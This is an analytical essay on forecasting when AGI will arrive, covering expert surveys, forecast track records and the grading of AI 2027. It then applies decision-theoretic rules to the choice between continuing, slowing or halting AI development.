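| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | AGI in non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AGI in non-physical work | 2047, if before 2100 |

The median LEAP expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree AGI existed before 2100, and 2050 is the median date only if that happens. The overall chance reaches 50% later, when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, since 80% of 62.5% is 50%. The experts' conditional forecast was 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so interpolating gives about 2057. This estimate is rough because it combines the medians of separate answers.

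It also matters when a survey's respondents answered. A journal published the results of Grace and colleagues' survey in October 2025, and in early 2026 Sarma and colleagues still called it the most recent large survey. But the researchers who took the survey had answered a year before the first reasoning models came out.

In a 2025 poll by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This view is about how AGI might be built, and it implies a late date only if the missing ideas take a long time to find. It is also hard to score as a forecast, because "current methods" keep changing.

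People on forecasting platforms have expected AGI sooner. According to Sarma and colleagues, the central estimates on prediction markets were in the 2030s by early 2026. On Metaculus, a site where anyone can submit forecasts, the expected wait had fallen from 50 years to about five, counting from 2025, even for a definition that included robotics. But the people on these sites choose to take part, and someone who predicts AGI in 2045 may not get a score until then.

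### How wording changes the answer

Grace and colleagues don't know why the forecast for full automation of labour was 69 years later than the one for high-level machine intelligence. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every job. Only the researchers asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The others first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made them think of the difficulties of automating them. Some may also have been thinking about when employers would adopt the machines, even though they were told not to.

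Even for one milestone, the form of the question changed the answers a lot. Half of the researchers were asked for the year by which high-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of existing, and their combined answer was 17 years away. The other half gave the chance of it within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and their answers implied a 50% chance within 34 years. The 2047 figure gives equal weight to the two groups, and nobody knows which way of asking is more accurate. Grace and colleagues also had to fit a curve to each person's three answers and then average the curves. Both steps involve judgement calls, as Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

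In an early round of LEAP, panelists predicted what share of the panel would eventually choose each of several scenarios as the best description of AI in 2030. They expected 23% to choose the "rapid" one. The Forecasting Research Institute first presented this as a 23% probability that the scenario would happen, and later corrected the wording in *Introducing LEAP*. The share and the probability can differ a lot. If AI in 2030 fell between two scenarios, a quarter of the panel might choose the faster one as the closer match, even though nobody thought it had fully come true. Economists did estimate a probability in a later survey, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports that they put the chance of exceptionally rapid progress at 14%.

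The wording of a question may also affect estimates of how much AI helps researchers. Anthropic's staff informally reported that AI made them 12 times as fast. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep using the best AI instead of an older model, GPT-5.2. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff, which Tadepalli calculates is equivalent to working only about 1.3 times as fast. The speed-ups at the two companies may really differ, but he suspects that asking for a multiple encourages large answers. For example, someone who would say "12 times" might hesitate to say "1,100% more productive".

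If rewording a question can move people's answers by decades, most of them probably don't have a settled date in mind. Changes in the answers to an identical question are more useful. The median answer in Grace and colleagues' surveys moved only one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, and the wording can't explain that.

### How recent forecasts turned out

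Many predictions about AI can now be checked. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared forecasts by superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and himself with 18 months of results. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it.

| What people forecast | Forecast | Result |
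|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
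| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| AI solves a famous open maths problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | AI researchers in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd had given the last of these only a 7% chance by December 2027. He had assumed there might be a bigger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights.

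He gives two main reasons for his other errors. The first is that progress had sped up in 2024 and he didn't know whether the new pace would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. The second is that he misread test scores. These scores tend to follow a curve where going from 2% to 4% is about as big an advance as going from 10% to 20%, so a small rise at the bottom can come just before a large one.

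Some forecasts were accurate or too optimistic. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The same group predicted 88% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and the result was 81%. But its forecast for Cybench, a cybersecurity test, was 20 percentage points too low. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now.

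Open Philanthropy published an analysis of an earlier Metaculus tournament that showed a similar split. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. So a forecaster who underestimated progress on benchmarks shouldn't simply move every predicted date earlier.

### Grading a whole scenario

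The AI Futures Project published its scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025 and graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 in February 2026. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that the measurable quantities were changing at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, an event the scenario placed 24 months after its starting point would take about 37 months.

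The forecasts in *AI 2027* varied widely in accuracy. It predicted yearly revenue of $18 billion for the leading company, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion. It predicted that a company would be worth $500 billion in June 2025, but OpenAI didn't reach that valuation until October. It also predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual score rose only to 74.5%.

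The overall grade depended on how Lifland and Kokotajlo combined these results. Averaging over individual predictions gave 75%, but they preferred to average over categories, so that a category with many predictions wouldn't dominate. It was also unclear what they had predicted about time horizons, because the graph they published contained an error. Progress was at 66% of the pace on that graph, but 104% of the pace in the forecast they had meant to publish.

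By August 2026, the AI Futures Project had raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%. At those speeds, the 24-month event would take 27 to 34 months. Some of the increase may have come from the group's decision to drop older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores. The group also acknowledged misses that couldn't be expressed as a percentage. In the scenario, for example, China's government merges the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but there was no sign that this had happened.

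### The older record of optimism

People who expect advanced AI soon have also been badly wrong. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists, because within five years AI would read scans better than they did. Hospitals still need radiologists. In 2019 Elon Musk said Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla only began carrying paying passengers in robotaxis in 2025, with a small fleet in one city.

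AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists 11 prominent public predictions. It had settled five of them by September 2026, and only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 had come true. The other four were Hinton's and one each by Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

This seems to contradict Todd, who thinks company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. He suggests that when leaders said something would take six months, a forecast of 6 to 18 months would have done fairly well. But a scorecard that marks predictions only as right or wrong counts a three-month delay the same as a ten-year delay. The website also selects for the loudest predictions, so its 20% success rate is weak evidence about ordinary ones.

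The accuracy of a forecast seems to depend more on the type of work than on who makes the prediction. AI has advanced faster than most people expected in mathematics and programming, where answers are often easy to check. Mistakes by radiologists and drivers can kill people, and reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job, so it makes sense to add more time to a forecast about replacing people in a job than to one about passing a test. Dismissing a forecast about automated AI research because robotaxi forecasts failed requires a reason to think that this research is more like driving than like mathematics. One reason is that its experiments are slow, but the research also includes a great deal of programming.

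### Combining probabilities

Suppose three forecasters give 80%, 30% and 5% for the same milestone by the same year. The plain average is 38%. Another method is to turn each probability into odds, p/(1 − p), and take their geometric mean:

(4 × 0.429 × 0.0526)^(1/3) ≈ 0.449

Turning this back into a probability gives 0.449/1.449, or 31%.

The plain average of 38% follows from the rules of probability if each figure comes from a different theory of AI progress, exactly one of the theories is true and all three are equally likely. For instance, one forecaster may think developers are travelling along a road, while another thinks they are searching a field. If the first theory instead has a 50% chance of being true, the second 30% and the third 20%, the weighted average is 50%.

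The geometric mean makes more sense if the forecasters share a theory and differ because each has judged the evidence a little differently. It also gives the same result whether the group updates before or after combining, because if new evidence doubles everyone's odds, the combined odds double too. The plain average does this only if the weights also change to favour the theories that predicted the evidence.

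But one extreme answer can dominate the geometric mean. If the third forecaster said 0.4%, the figure Allyn-Feuer and Sanders got by multiplying the probabilities of ten steps, the geometric mean would fall from 31% to 16%, and the plain average only from 38% to 37%. Before using the geometric mean, it is worth checking whether strong evidence supports the extreme figure, because a tiny probability that depends on one uncertain theory shouldn't have so much influence.

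Combining forecasters' probabilities for each year is usually better than averaging their predicted dates. If one person expects AGI around 2028 and another around 2060, the average is 2044, when neither thinks it especially likely to arrive. Combining their probabilities keeps both the early and the late possibility.

Forecasters should also leave some probability for every available model being wrong. In August 2026 Brendan Halstead, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, used the project's model and got a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. Lifland also moved his date later to allow for unknown mistakes in the model. But such mistakes can go in either direction, and three months later METR's report suggested that the model had forecast progress that was too slow.

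### When agreement is evidence

Suppose three people each start at 30%, then see evidence that triples their odds. All three now say 56%. If they saw the same report, 56% is the right answer for the group. If they saw three unrelated pieces of evidence, the starting odds should be tripled three times, which gives 92%. The plain average and the geometric mean both give 56% in either case, because neither accounts for whether the evidence was shared.

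There is a formula for how much a crowd of similar forecasters is worth. If n estimates are equally accurate and the errors of every pair have a correlation of ρ, their average is as accurate as the average of this many independent estimates:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the errors of 100 equally accurate forecasters have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, averaging their forecasts is only about as accurate as averaging two independent ones. A larger survey will show more precisely what researchers think, but it can't correct a mistake that most of them share.

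In August 2026, Kokotajlo was struck that forecasts based on time horizons, coding uplift and revenue gave nearly the same date for an Automated Coder, which made him somewhat more confident. The three methods use different data, but the same people chose the inputs for all of them, and the AI Futures Project admitted that it might have been unconsciously biased towards its existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs, although Lifland had seen those of the simplified uplift model. Despite the agreement between the methods, they were still surprised in November.

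Many people have changed their forecasts since then. Mowshowitz reports that the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. If they were mostly responding to METR's report, their agreement adds little evidence beyond METR's findings. Their reasoning may still be useful, especially if they have other evidence for it. One way to check how much they relied on the report is to ask what each of them would believe if METR withdrew it.

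### Changing a forecast in both directions

Kokotajlo has an unusually long record of revising his forecasts. This table shows his median date for AGI, by which he now means TED-AI. Most of the data comes from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

| Date of forecast | Median for AGI | Background |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | Inferred from a 30% chance by 2040 |
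| Early 2020 | About 2050 | Inferred from a 40% chance by 2040 |
| November 2020 | 2030 | About a "point of no return", a different target |
| August 2021 | 2029 | |
| December 2022 | 2027 | He had recently joined OpenAI |
| February 2025 | 2028 | Persuaded by work on the gap between benchmarks and real research |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | Progress had been slower than in *AI 2027* |
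| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | Coding agents had improved faster than he expected |

When Kokotajlo and his colleagues published *AI 2027*, they thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI, but his median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. After his date moved later, several newspapers mistakenly reported that he had postponed a prediction of AGI in 2027.

A median can also move later without any bad news. If the chance of AGI is always 10% a year, the median wait is always about six and a half years, so the median date moves a year later each year. Kokotajlo's median was about four and a half years away in December 2022 and about five years away in January 2026. It would have been more worrying if he had kept 2027 as his median until the end of 2026 and then moved it.

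His changes in 2025 and 2026 went in both directions, as they should if he was following the evidence. Someone who can predict which way their next change will go should make that change now. Tadepalli complains that people's reactions to METR's report were "suspiciously asymmetric" and lists evidence on the other side, such as Google DeepMind's return to the front of the field with research automation results that look more like OpenAI's than Anthropic's. A forecaster who moved several years earlier because of METR's report should have been willing to move later if METR had found no speed-up.

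Deciding beforehand how you will respond to new evidence makes it easier to be consistent. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that an Automated Coder will arrive by the end of 2028. She plans to check METR's longest 50% time horizon in June 2027, which should be about 100 hours if it keeps doubling every 3.6 months. She thinks it has an 80% chance of reaching at least 80 hours if the Automated Coder will arrive by her date, and a 40% chance if it won't. By Bayes' rule, she should raise her forecast to 67% if the horizon reaches 80 hours and lower it to 25% if it doesn't. She gives the first result a 60% chance, so the average of her two possible forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.6 × 67% + 0.4 × 25% = 50%, which matches her current forecast. If she planned to raise her forecast after the first result but stay at 50% after the second, her figures would be inconsistent.

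She should also write down what she will do if METR stops publishing the measure or the tasks become too easy. Sarma and colleagues suggest that people should also rethink forecasts that advanced AI is far off if AI completes several-week software projects without help or automates more than half of AI research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says some superforecasters gave an 8% chance that AI would soon progress as much in two years as it would in six at the 2018 to 2024 pace. They would raise that to 18% if AI could beat human researchers on month-long projects.

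It can also help to compare a forecaster's answers with one another. In spring 2026 the median LEAP expert expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030. AI's time horizon at that success rate was then 1.5 hours, so reaching eight hours would take 2.4 doublings. Even at the old pace of one doubling every seven months, that would happen in September 2027. An expert who said 2030 must have expected a sharp slowdown, but the same group expected the horizon to more than double by the end of the year.

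### What a good record can and cannot show

A good record over 18 months is only weak evidence that someone can predict when AGI will arrive. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a forecaster understands what AGI requires. She has an 80% chance of a good short-term record if she does, and a 60% chance if she only knows how to extend recent trends. A good record should then raise our confidence that she understands what AGI requires from 20% to 25%.

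A large number of forecasts can make a record look stronger than it is. Many of the errors Todd found arose because the faster pace of progress after 2024 continued, so someone who guessed that correctly could be right about a dozen benchmarks at once. Some people will also do well by luck. If 1,000 people answer five yes-or-no questions by tossing coins, about 31 will get all five right.

AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that researchers still need to find out how quickly this performance declines as questions become less ordinary, including questions about what would happen if some other event came first. The arrival of AGI is an extreme case, because it will happen at most once. A bad record is more informative than a good one. Someone whose forecasts for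 the next year have repeatedly been wrong in the same direction probably has a mistaken view of the pace of progress, and a forecast for 2035 that relies on that view will be wrong too.

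## Choosing a policy when the probabilities cannot be trusted

Governments and AI companies have to choose policies before anyone knows whose forecasts are right, and carrying on as before is also a choice. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing when the probabilities are doubtful. People who accept the same facts can reach different decisions if they use different rules.

### Three rules and one table

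The losses in this table are invented, and larger numbers are worse. "Near" means a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive within three years if development continued as it is now, and "far" means it would take decades.

| Policy | Loss if near | Loss if far | Worst loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 100 | 0 | 100 | 85 |
| Slow | 40 | 10 | 40 | 25 |
| Halt | 15 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

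The usual rule is to weight each loss by its probability and choose the policy with the lowest total. If p is the chance of "near", then

expected loss = p × (loss if near) + (1 − p) × (loss if far)

The expected loss is 100p for continuing, 10 + 30p for slowing and 30 − 15p for halting. Continuing is best when p is below 14%, slowing when p is between 14% and 44%, and halting when p is above 44%. At 30%, for example, the expected losses are 30, 19 and 25.5.

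The expected-value rule assumes that the person choosing has a single probability they trust, which few people do in this case. Lifland and colleagues' range for TED-AI before 2028, 35% to 65%, would fall on both sides of the 44% line. Someone with no idea might give "near" and "far" equal chances, which favours halting. But without learning anything new, they could split "far" into "within 30 years" and "later" and give all three equal chances. "Near" would then drop to 33%, and slowing would be best.

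The rule also assumes that every loss fits on one scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes a test for this. Suppose someone can't say whether a ten-year delay to new medicines is worse than a certain risk of catastrophe. If the two were equally bad, adding a month to the delay would make it the worse option. If the person still can't say which is worse, no single number represents how bad the delay is. One proposal is to imagine a committee whose members each have their own loss table, and to allow any policy that at least one member would choose. This avoids false precision, but it often leaves several policies allowed.

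A second rule, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, is to choose the policy whose worst loss is smallest. Here that policy is halting, because its loss can't exceed 30. The rule needs no probabilities, and the main objection is that it ignores them even when they are reliable. If everyone agreed that the chance of "near" was 1%, halting would have an expected loss of almost 30 and continuing would have an expected loss of 1, but the rule would still favour halting. The rule also gives a lot of influence to whoever can imagine the worst outcome. If someone described a future in which a halt led to a war with a loss of 150, the rule would favour slowing instead, however unlikely the war was.

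Leonard Savage, another statistician, suggested comparing policies by their regret instead, which is the difference between what a policy loses and what the best policy would have lost in the same future. If AI is near, the best policy loses 15, so the regrets are 85 for continuing, 25 for slowing and 0 for halting. If AI is far, they are 0, 10 and 30. Minimax regret means choosing the policy whose largest regret is smallest, which here is slowing, at 25.

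This rule is less pessimistic than Wald's because it doesn't count losses that nobody could have avoided. Oddly, though, adding a policy that nobody using the rule would choose can change which policy is best under it. Suppose someone proposes a permanent ban that would lose 5 if AI is near and 80 if it is far. The smallest possible loss if AI is near is now 5, which raises the largest regret for slowing to 35. The largest regret for halting stays at 30, so halting becomes the best policy. The ban's own largest regret is 80, so it would not be chosen.

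### Changing one loss

In the table, halting has a loss of 30 if AI turns out to be far, because people wait for benefits and get no extra safety in return. How bad that is depends partly on what people value, so the next table changes only that number.

| Loss from halting if far | Halting has the lowest expected loss when "near" is above | Smallest worst loss | Smallest largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
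| 20 | 29% | Halt | Halt |
| 30 | 44% | Halt | Slow |
| 50 | 62% | Slow | Slow |

Two people who both put the chance of "near" at 35% should choose different policies if one assigns a loss of 20 to an unnecessary halt and the other assigns 30. To persuade the second person to halt, someone would have to move their forecast from 35% to above 44% or convince them that delay is less harmful than they think. Sarma and colleagues make the same point about a government official and a venture capitalist, who may accept identical forecasts but weigh security against innovation differently. So when people disagree about policy, it helps to ask how bad they think each possible mistake would be, as well as when they expect advanced AI.

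### Using a range of probabilities

Many people know something about the odds but cannot name a single figure. An example from Daniel Ellsberg shows how they tend to behave. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the rest are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, but they would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first choice suggests that they think black is less likely than red, and the second suggests the opposite, so no single set of probabilities fits both.

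In 1989 the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler gave a rule that does fit. The person keeps a set of probabilities, C, works out the expected loss of each policy under every probability in the set, and judges the policy by the worst of these figures:

choose the policy with the smallest max over P in C of E_P[loss]

They proved that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions must behave as if they followed this rule. Most of the conditions are standard, but two matter most. The first, uncertainty aversion, is that someone who is indifferent between two gambles never thinks a mixture of them is worse. The second is that mixing each of two gambles with the same sure thing never changes which one the person prefers.

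Suppose the credible forecasts for "near" run from 10% to 40%. Continuing and slowing have their highest expected losses at the top of the range, 40 and 22. Halting has its highest at the bottom, 28.5. Slowing is best under the rule because its highest expected loss is the smallest of the three. If the range runs from 10% to 70%, the highest expected loss for slowing rises to 31, and halting is best. With a range of 0% to 100%, the rule gives the same answer as Wald's, and with a single probability it gives the same answer as expected value.

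A common objection is that this is too pessimistic, because one extreme forecaster can decide the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes some softer versions. One averages the expected loss under the best estimate with the worst expected loss, but someone has to choose the weights, giving the best estimate more weight the more they trust it. With a best estimate of 30%, a range of 10% to 70% and equal weights, slowing scores 25 (the average of 19 and 31) and halting scores 27, so slowing is best again.

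Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) raise a deeper objection in *The ambiguity aversion literature*, arguing that people who treat Ellsberg's choices as rational end up letting sunk costs affect their decisions or refusing information. For example, an official might put the chance of "near" at exactly 30% and plan to slow development. She could look at the result of a new test, but half of her advisers think a pass would prove that AI is near and a failure that it is far, while the other half think the reverse. Whatever the result, one group will then put the chance at 100% and the other at 0%. If she updates each view separately and applies the rule, she will halt development. She currently judges halting to be worse than slowing, so she would rather not see the result.

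Al-Najjar and Weinstein think people make Ellsberg's choices because they are used to situations where someone may have fixed the odds. That is a plausible explanation of those choices, but it doesn't help an official who has no single probability to use. A range of probabilities is still a good way for her to find out whether the disagreement among forecasters matters, even if she doesn't base her decision on the worst figure.

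### Testing policies against many futures

Researchers at RAND, which advises governments, developed a method called robust decision making for problems like this. They look for a policy that does well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of plausible futures, even if it isn't the best in any of them. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe it as running the usual analysis backwards:

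1. The people making the decision set out their goals, their options and what they are unsure about.
2. Analysts run a computer model hundreds or thousands of times, with different assumptions each time, to see how a proposed plan performs.
3. They look for the conditions that separate the runs where the plan fails from those where it succeeds.
4. They change the plan to deal with those conditions, weigh the extra cost, and test it again.

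One of their cases is a Southern California water agency whose 2005 plan relied on using far more groundwater and recycled water, and took no account of climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 simulated futures and counted it as a failure if it cost at least 20% more than the agency's best estimate. It failed in nearly 120. Most of the failures came from three things happening together: less rain, less of that rain soaking into the ground, and climate change affecting imported water more than expected. The agency then considered keeping the same first steps but checking every five years whether supply was falling behind demand, and acting if the gap grew too large. This cut the failures to about 30. Adding some recycling and storage at the start cut them to 25. Even people who doubted climate change supported the new plan, since they could agree on what to do without agreeing on a forecast.

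The same method can show that a result depends on a single hidden assumption. In 2007 the US Congress was deciding whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. Two government agencies estimated that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money, because they assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after a big attack. RAND varied that assumption and 16 others, and found that the guarantee saved taxpayers money under almost any other assumption about what Congress would pay.

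Lempert and colleagues suggest asking what you would have to believe to reject one option and choose another. In the invented table, you would have to believe the chance of "near" is above 14% to choose slowing over continuing, and above 44% to choose halting over slowing. It also helps to know where each policy is close to the best. Continuing has an expected loss within 10 points of the lowest available when that chance is between 0% and 29%, slowing when it is between 0% and 67%, and halting when it is between 22% and 100%. People who disagree about whether the chance is 5% or 60% could therefore all accept slowing.

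The method still relies partly on probabilities. Someone who took every figure from 0% to 100% equally seriously would find that halting is close to best over the widest range, so the choice of policy depends heavily on which futures the analysts consider plausible. A plan that fails in 120 of 200 simulations has a 60% chance of failing only if all 200 are equally likely. AI forecasters also have nothing comparable to water engineers' well-tested models of rivers and aquifers. Progress was too slow in nearly all of the many simulations that the AI Futures Project ran before METR's November report.

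### RAND's advice on AGI

Sarma and colleagues, also at RAND, apply this kind of thinking to AGI without running any simulations. They want governments to treat AGI forecasts the way defence planners treat the possibility of a war over Taiwan. Those planners prepare for anything that is plausible and serious enough, without waiting to agree on the odds.

Sarma and colleagues give the case for and against preparing early. If advanced AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments aren't ready, the harm could be severe and obvious. If it doesn't arrive until 2050, the technical staff and testing facilities produced by early preparation will still be useful. But badly designed rules can favour large companies over small ones and discourage research, and nobody can count the inventions that never happened. People can also use the possibility of catastrophe to justify almost any amount of spending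 on precautions.

They therefore separate policies that make sense on any timeline from those that depend on one. The first group includes government expertise, the ability to test AI systems, ways to track progress and forums for international talks. Strict safety requirements in the near future depend on AI being close, while waiting to see what happens to jobs depends on it being further away. They also match each kind of policy to a different kind of evidence:

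- Security measures should respond to what a model can do, before its release, and should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines. A model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists.
- Support for research and training should continue whatever the forecasts, because stopping and restarting is expensive.
- Help for workers can wait for measurable effects on jobs and wages, but governments need to build the systems for delivering it years ahead.

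Sarma and colleagues recommend agreeing in advance on results that would make a government reconsider its policy, but they are wary of "trip wires" that would set off a response automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and outgrown tests that were supposed to last for years, and policy changed little each time. They think this is partly because it is hard to specify the right threshold beforehand, and people argue about what it means when AI crosses it. This fairly describes what happened with Anthropic's threshold for faster progress. But a government that only promises to reconsider can keep discussing its policy without acting, and if horizons double every 3.6 months, they will double more than three times in a year of discussion.

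The policies that suit every timeline are also easy to agree on. Hardly anyone objects to governments knowing more about AI, for example. Whether to slow or halt development depends on the timeline, so the framework's advice to officials on that choice is mostly to state their assumptions and check them often. Sarma and colleagues also admit that much of the preparation they recommend won't be finished in time if the shortest credible forecasts are right.

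### Paying to keep options open

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) studies decisions such as whether to develop a piece of wild land. An owner who leaves the land alone can still develop it after learning that it wasn't worth preserving, but an owner who builds on it can't restore it after learning that it was precious. Leaving it alone therefore has an extra value, now called quasi-option value, on top of what the wilderness seems to be worth today. This holds even for someone who cares only about the average result. According to the OECD, quasi-option value requires uncertainty, a choice that can't be undone, and a chance to learn more before making it.

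The loss table so far has left out the chance to learn more before deciding. Suppose that slowing for one year causes a loss of 5 whether or not AI is near, and that by the end of the year everyone will know which is true. The government can then halt if AI is near, for a total loss of 20, or continue if it isn't, for a total loss of 5.

At a 30% chance of "near", this plan has an expected loss of 9.5, compared with 19 for the best of the original policies. Its expected loss is the lowest whenever that chance is between 6% and 83%. Its worst-case loss (20) and worst-case regret (5) are also the lowest, so it is now the best choice under all three rules. The government therefore doesn't have to settle most of the disagreement over probabilities yet.

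That depends on getting good information during the year. Suppose the government automatically follows a test that is right 90% of the time in either future. The expected losses become 28.5 if AI is near and 8 if it is far, which is still better than the 40 and 10 from staying slow. If the test is right only 70% of the time, they become 45.5 and 14, which is worse than staying slow in both futures. If nobody measures anything during the year, the wait adds 5 to the government's loss and provides no information.

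*Information and the concept of option value* adds that the extra value can't exceed the value of the information, and that some conclusions change when the choice isn't all or nothing. The second point matters for AI because development can be slowed without being halted. A slower pace can produce information about new systems that a halt would not, but it also carries some of the risk that a halt would avoid.

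People usually cite the value of keeping options open as a reason not to build advanced AI. A company can't recall a model once thieves have copied it, and people who lost control of an AI system might never regain it. But the OECD points out that a policy's costs, and the benefits it gives up, can also be irreversible. If a halt delays a cure, people die waiting for it. Research teams break up and take years to rebuild. A country that halts alone may lose its lead, and with it much of its influence over how others build AI. A halt with a fixed end date probably closes fewer options than losing control of an AI system would, but that is much harder to claim for an indefinite ban.

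### Small chances and enormous losses

Slowing can be the better choice even when advanced AI is probably far away. If the chance of "near" is 20%, "far" is four times as likely, but slowing still has a lower expected loss than continuing (16 against 20). People who dismiss the risk because nobody can show that it will happen therefore have to argue that the chance of "near" is below 14%, or that the losses in the table are wrong.

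The opposite mistake is to let a tiny chance of a vast loss settle everything. In the 17th century Blaise Pascal argued that people should live as if God exists, because even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite cost. A finite loss can have much the same effect if it is big enough. If continuing would lose L when AI is near, slowing has a lower expected loss than continuing as soon as the chance of "near" is above

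10 / (L − 30)

This is 14% when L is 100, about one in 100,000 when L is a million, and about one in 100 million when L is a billion, so anyone can win the argument by choosing a larger L.

Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, calls the willingness to make this kind of trade "fanaticism". It is hard to avoid. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has at least one of three unpleasant features. Suppose someone is certain to receive something good, and you offer to make the prize vastly better in return for cutting the chance of getting it by one hundredth of its current value. That looks like a good deal, and so does each further deal on the same terms. After 1,000 deals, the chance is about one in 23,000. The person can accept that this tiny chance is better than the original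 certainty, which is reckless. They can refuse one of the deals, passing up an enormous gain to avoid a tiny extra risk, which is timid. Or they can say that each deal was an improvement but the whole series was not, which means giving up the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

Timidity can lead to unreasonable choices, though it may sound sensible. Tomi Francis's summary of the paradox gives the example of someone who runs out of toilet paper because they won't risk being hit by a car on the way to the shops. Some philosophers would treat any probability below a certain level as zero, but it is hard to decide where to set that level and what to count as one risk. For example, someone who ignores a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster every day will face a 31% chance of it over ten years.

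In practice, continuing AI development and halting it both carry tiny chances of vast losses. Continuing could conceivably end civilisation, and a halt could conceivably leave it defenceless against some other catastrophe. If both chances are around one in a billion, the decision depends on the ratio between two numbers that nobody can estimate, so it is better to set both aside and decide on the other considerations.

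Few forecasts for advanced AI are close to that small. Davidson's prior gave AGI a 1% to 18% chance by 2036. People buy insurance against risks as small as the 0.4% that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave for a much more demanding milestone. At 0.4%, continuing has the lowest expected loss in the original table. Someone who accepts that probability and still wants to slow development has to argue that the loss from continuing when AI is near is more than about 2,500, rather than the table's 100.

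It also helps to ask whether any evidence could change the probability. A report like METR's can move a forecast for 2027 in either direction. But nobody can say what observation would lower an estimate from one in a billion to one in a trillion, even though that change would make the expected loss a thousand times smaller.

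## Applying the estimate to continuing, slowing or halting development

Dario Amodei and the AI Futures Project both think AI may soon be able to build its own successors. The Project wants a pause as soon as possible, while Amodei calls one "infeasible and undesirable". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, disagrees with Amodei mainly about how many years it will take to learn to build superintelligence safely and whether the United States can get those years without an agreement with China.

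### The case for continuing

Delaying a technology that could cure diseases means that some people die who might have lived. Nick Bostrom builds on this in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which considers only people who are alive now. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, because nearly everyone alive today will die of old age or disease unless medicine improves enormously. In his simplest calculation, people have about 40 years left on average, but would have about 1,400 if superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy young adult. If P is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, building it lengthens the average life when

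(1 − P) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any P below about 97%.

This compares building superintelligence now with never building it, but many people who want a halt would like to build it later, when it is safer. About 0.75% of the world's people die each year. If P is 20%, waiting a year deprives roughly 0.6% of people of a very long life, because the 0.75% who die would each have had an 80% chance of one. By this rough estimate, the wait is worthwhile if it lowers P by more than 0.6 percentage points. Bostrom's fuller models include safety research, and in them the best course is often to reach the capability fast and then pause briefly before full deployment. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

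Leaving out future generations greatly changes how long a delay is justified. Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that, for a utilitarian who counts them equally with people alive today, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

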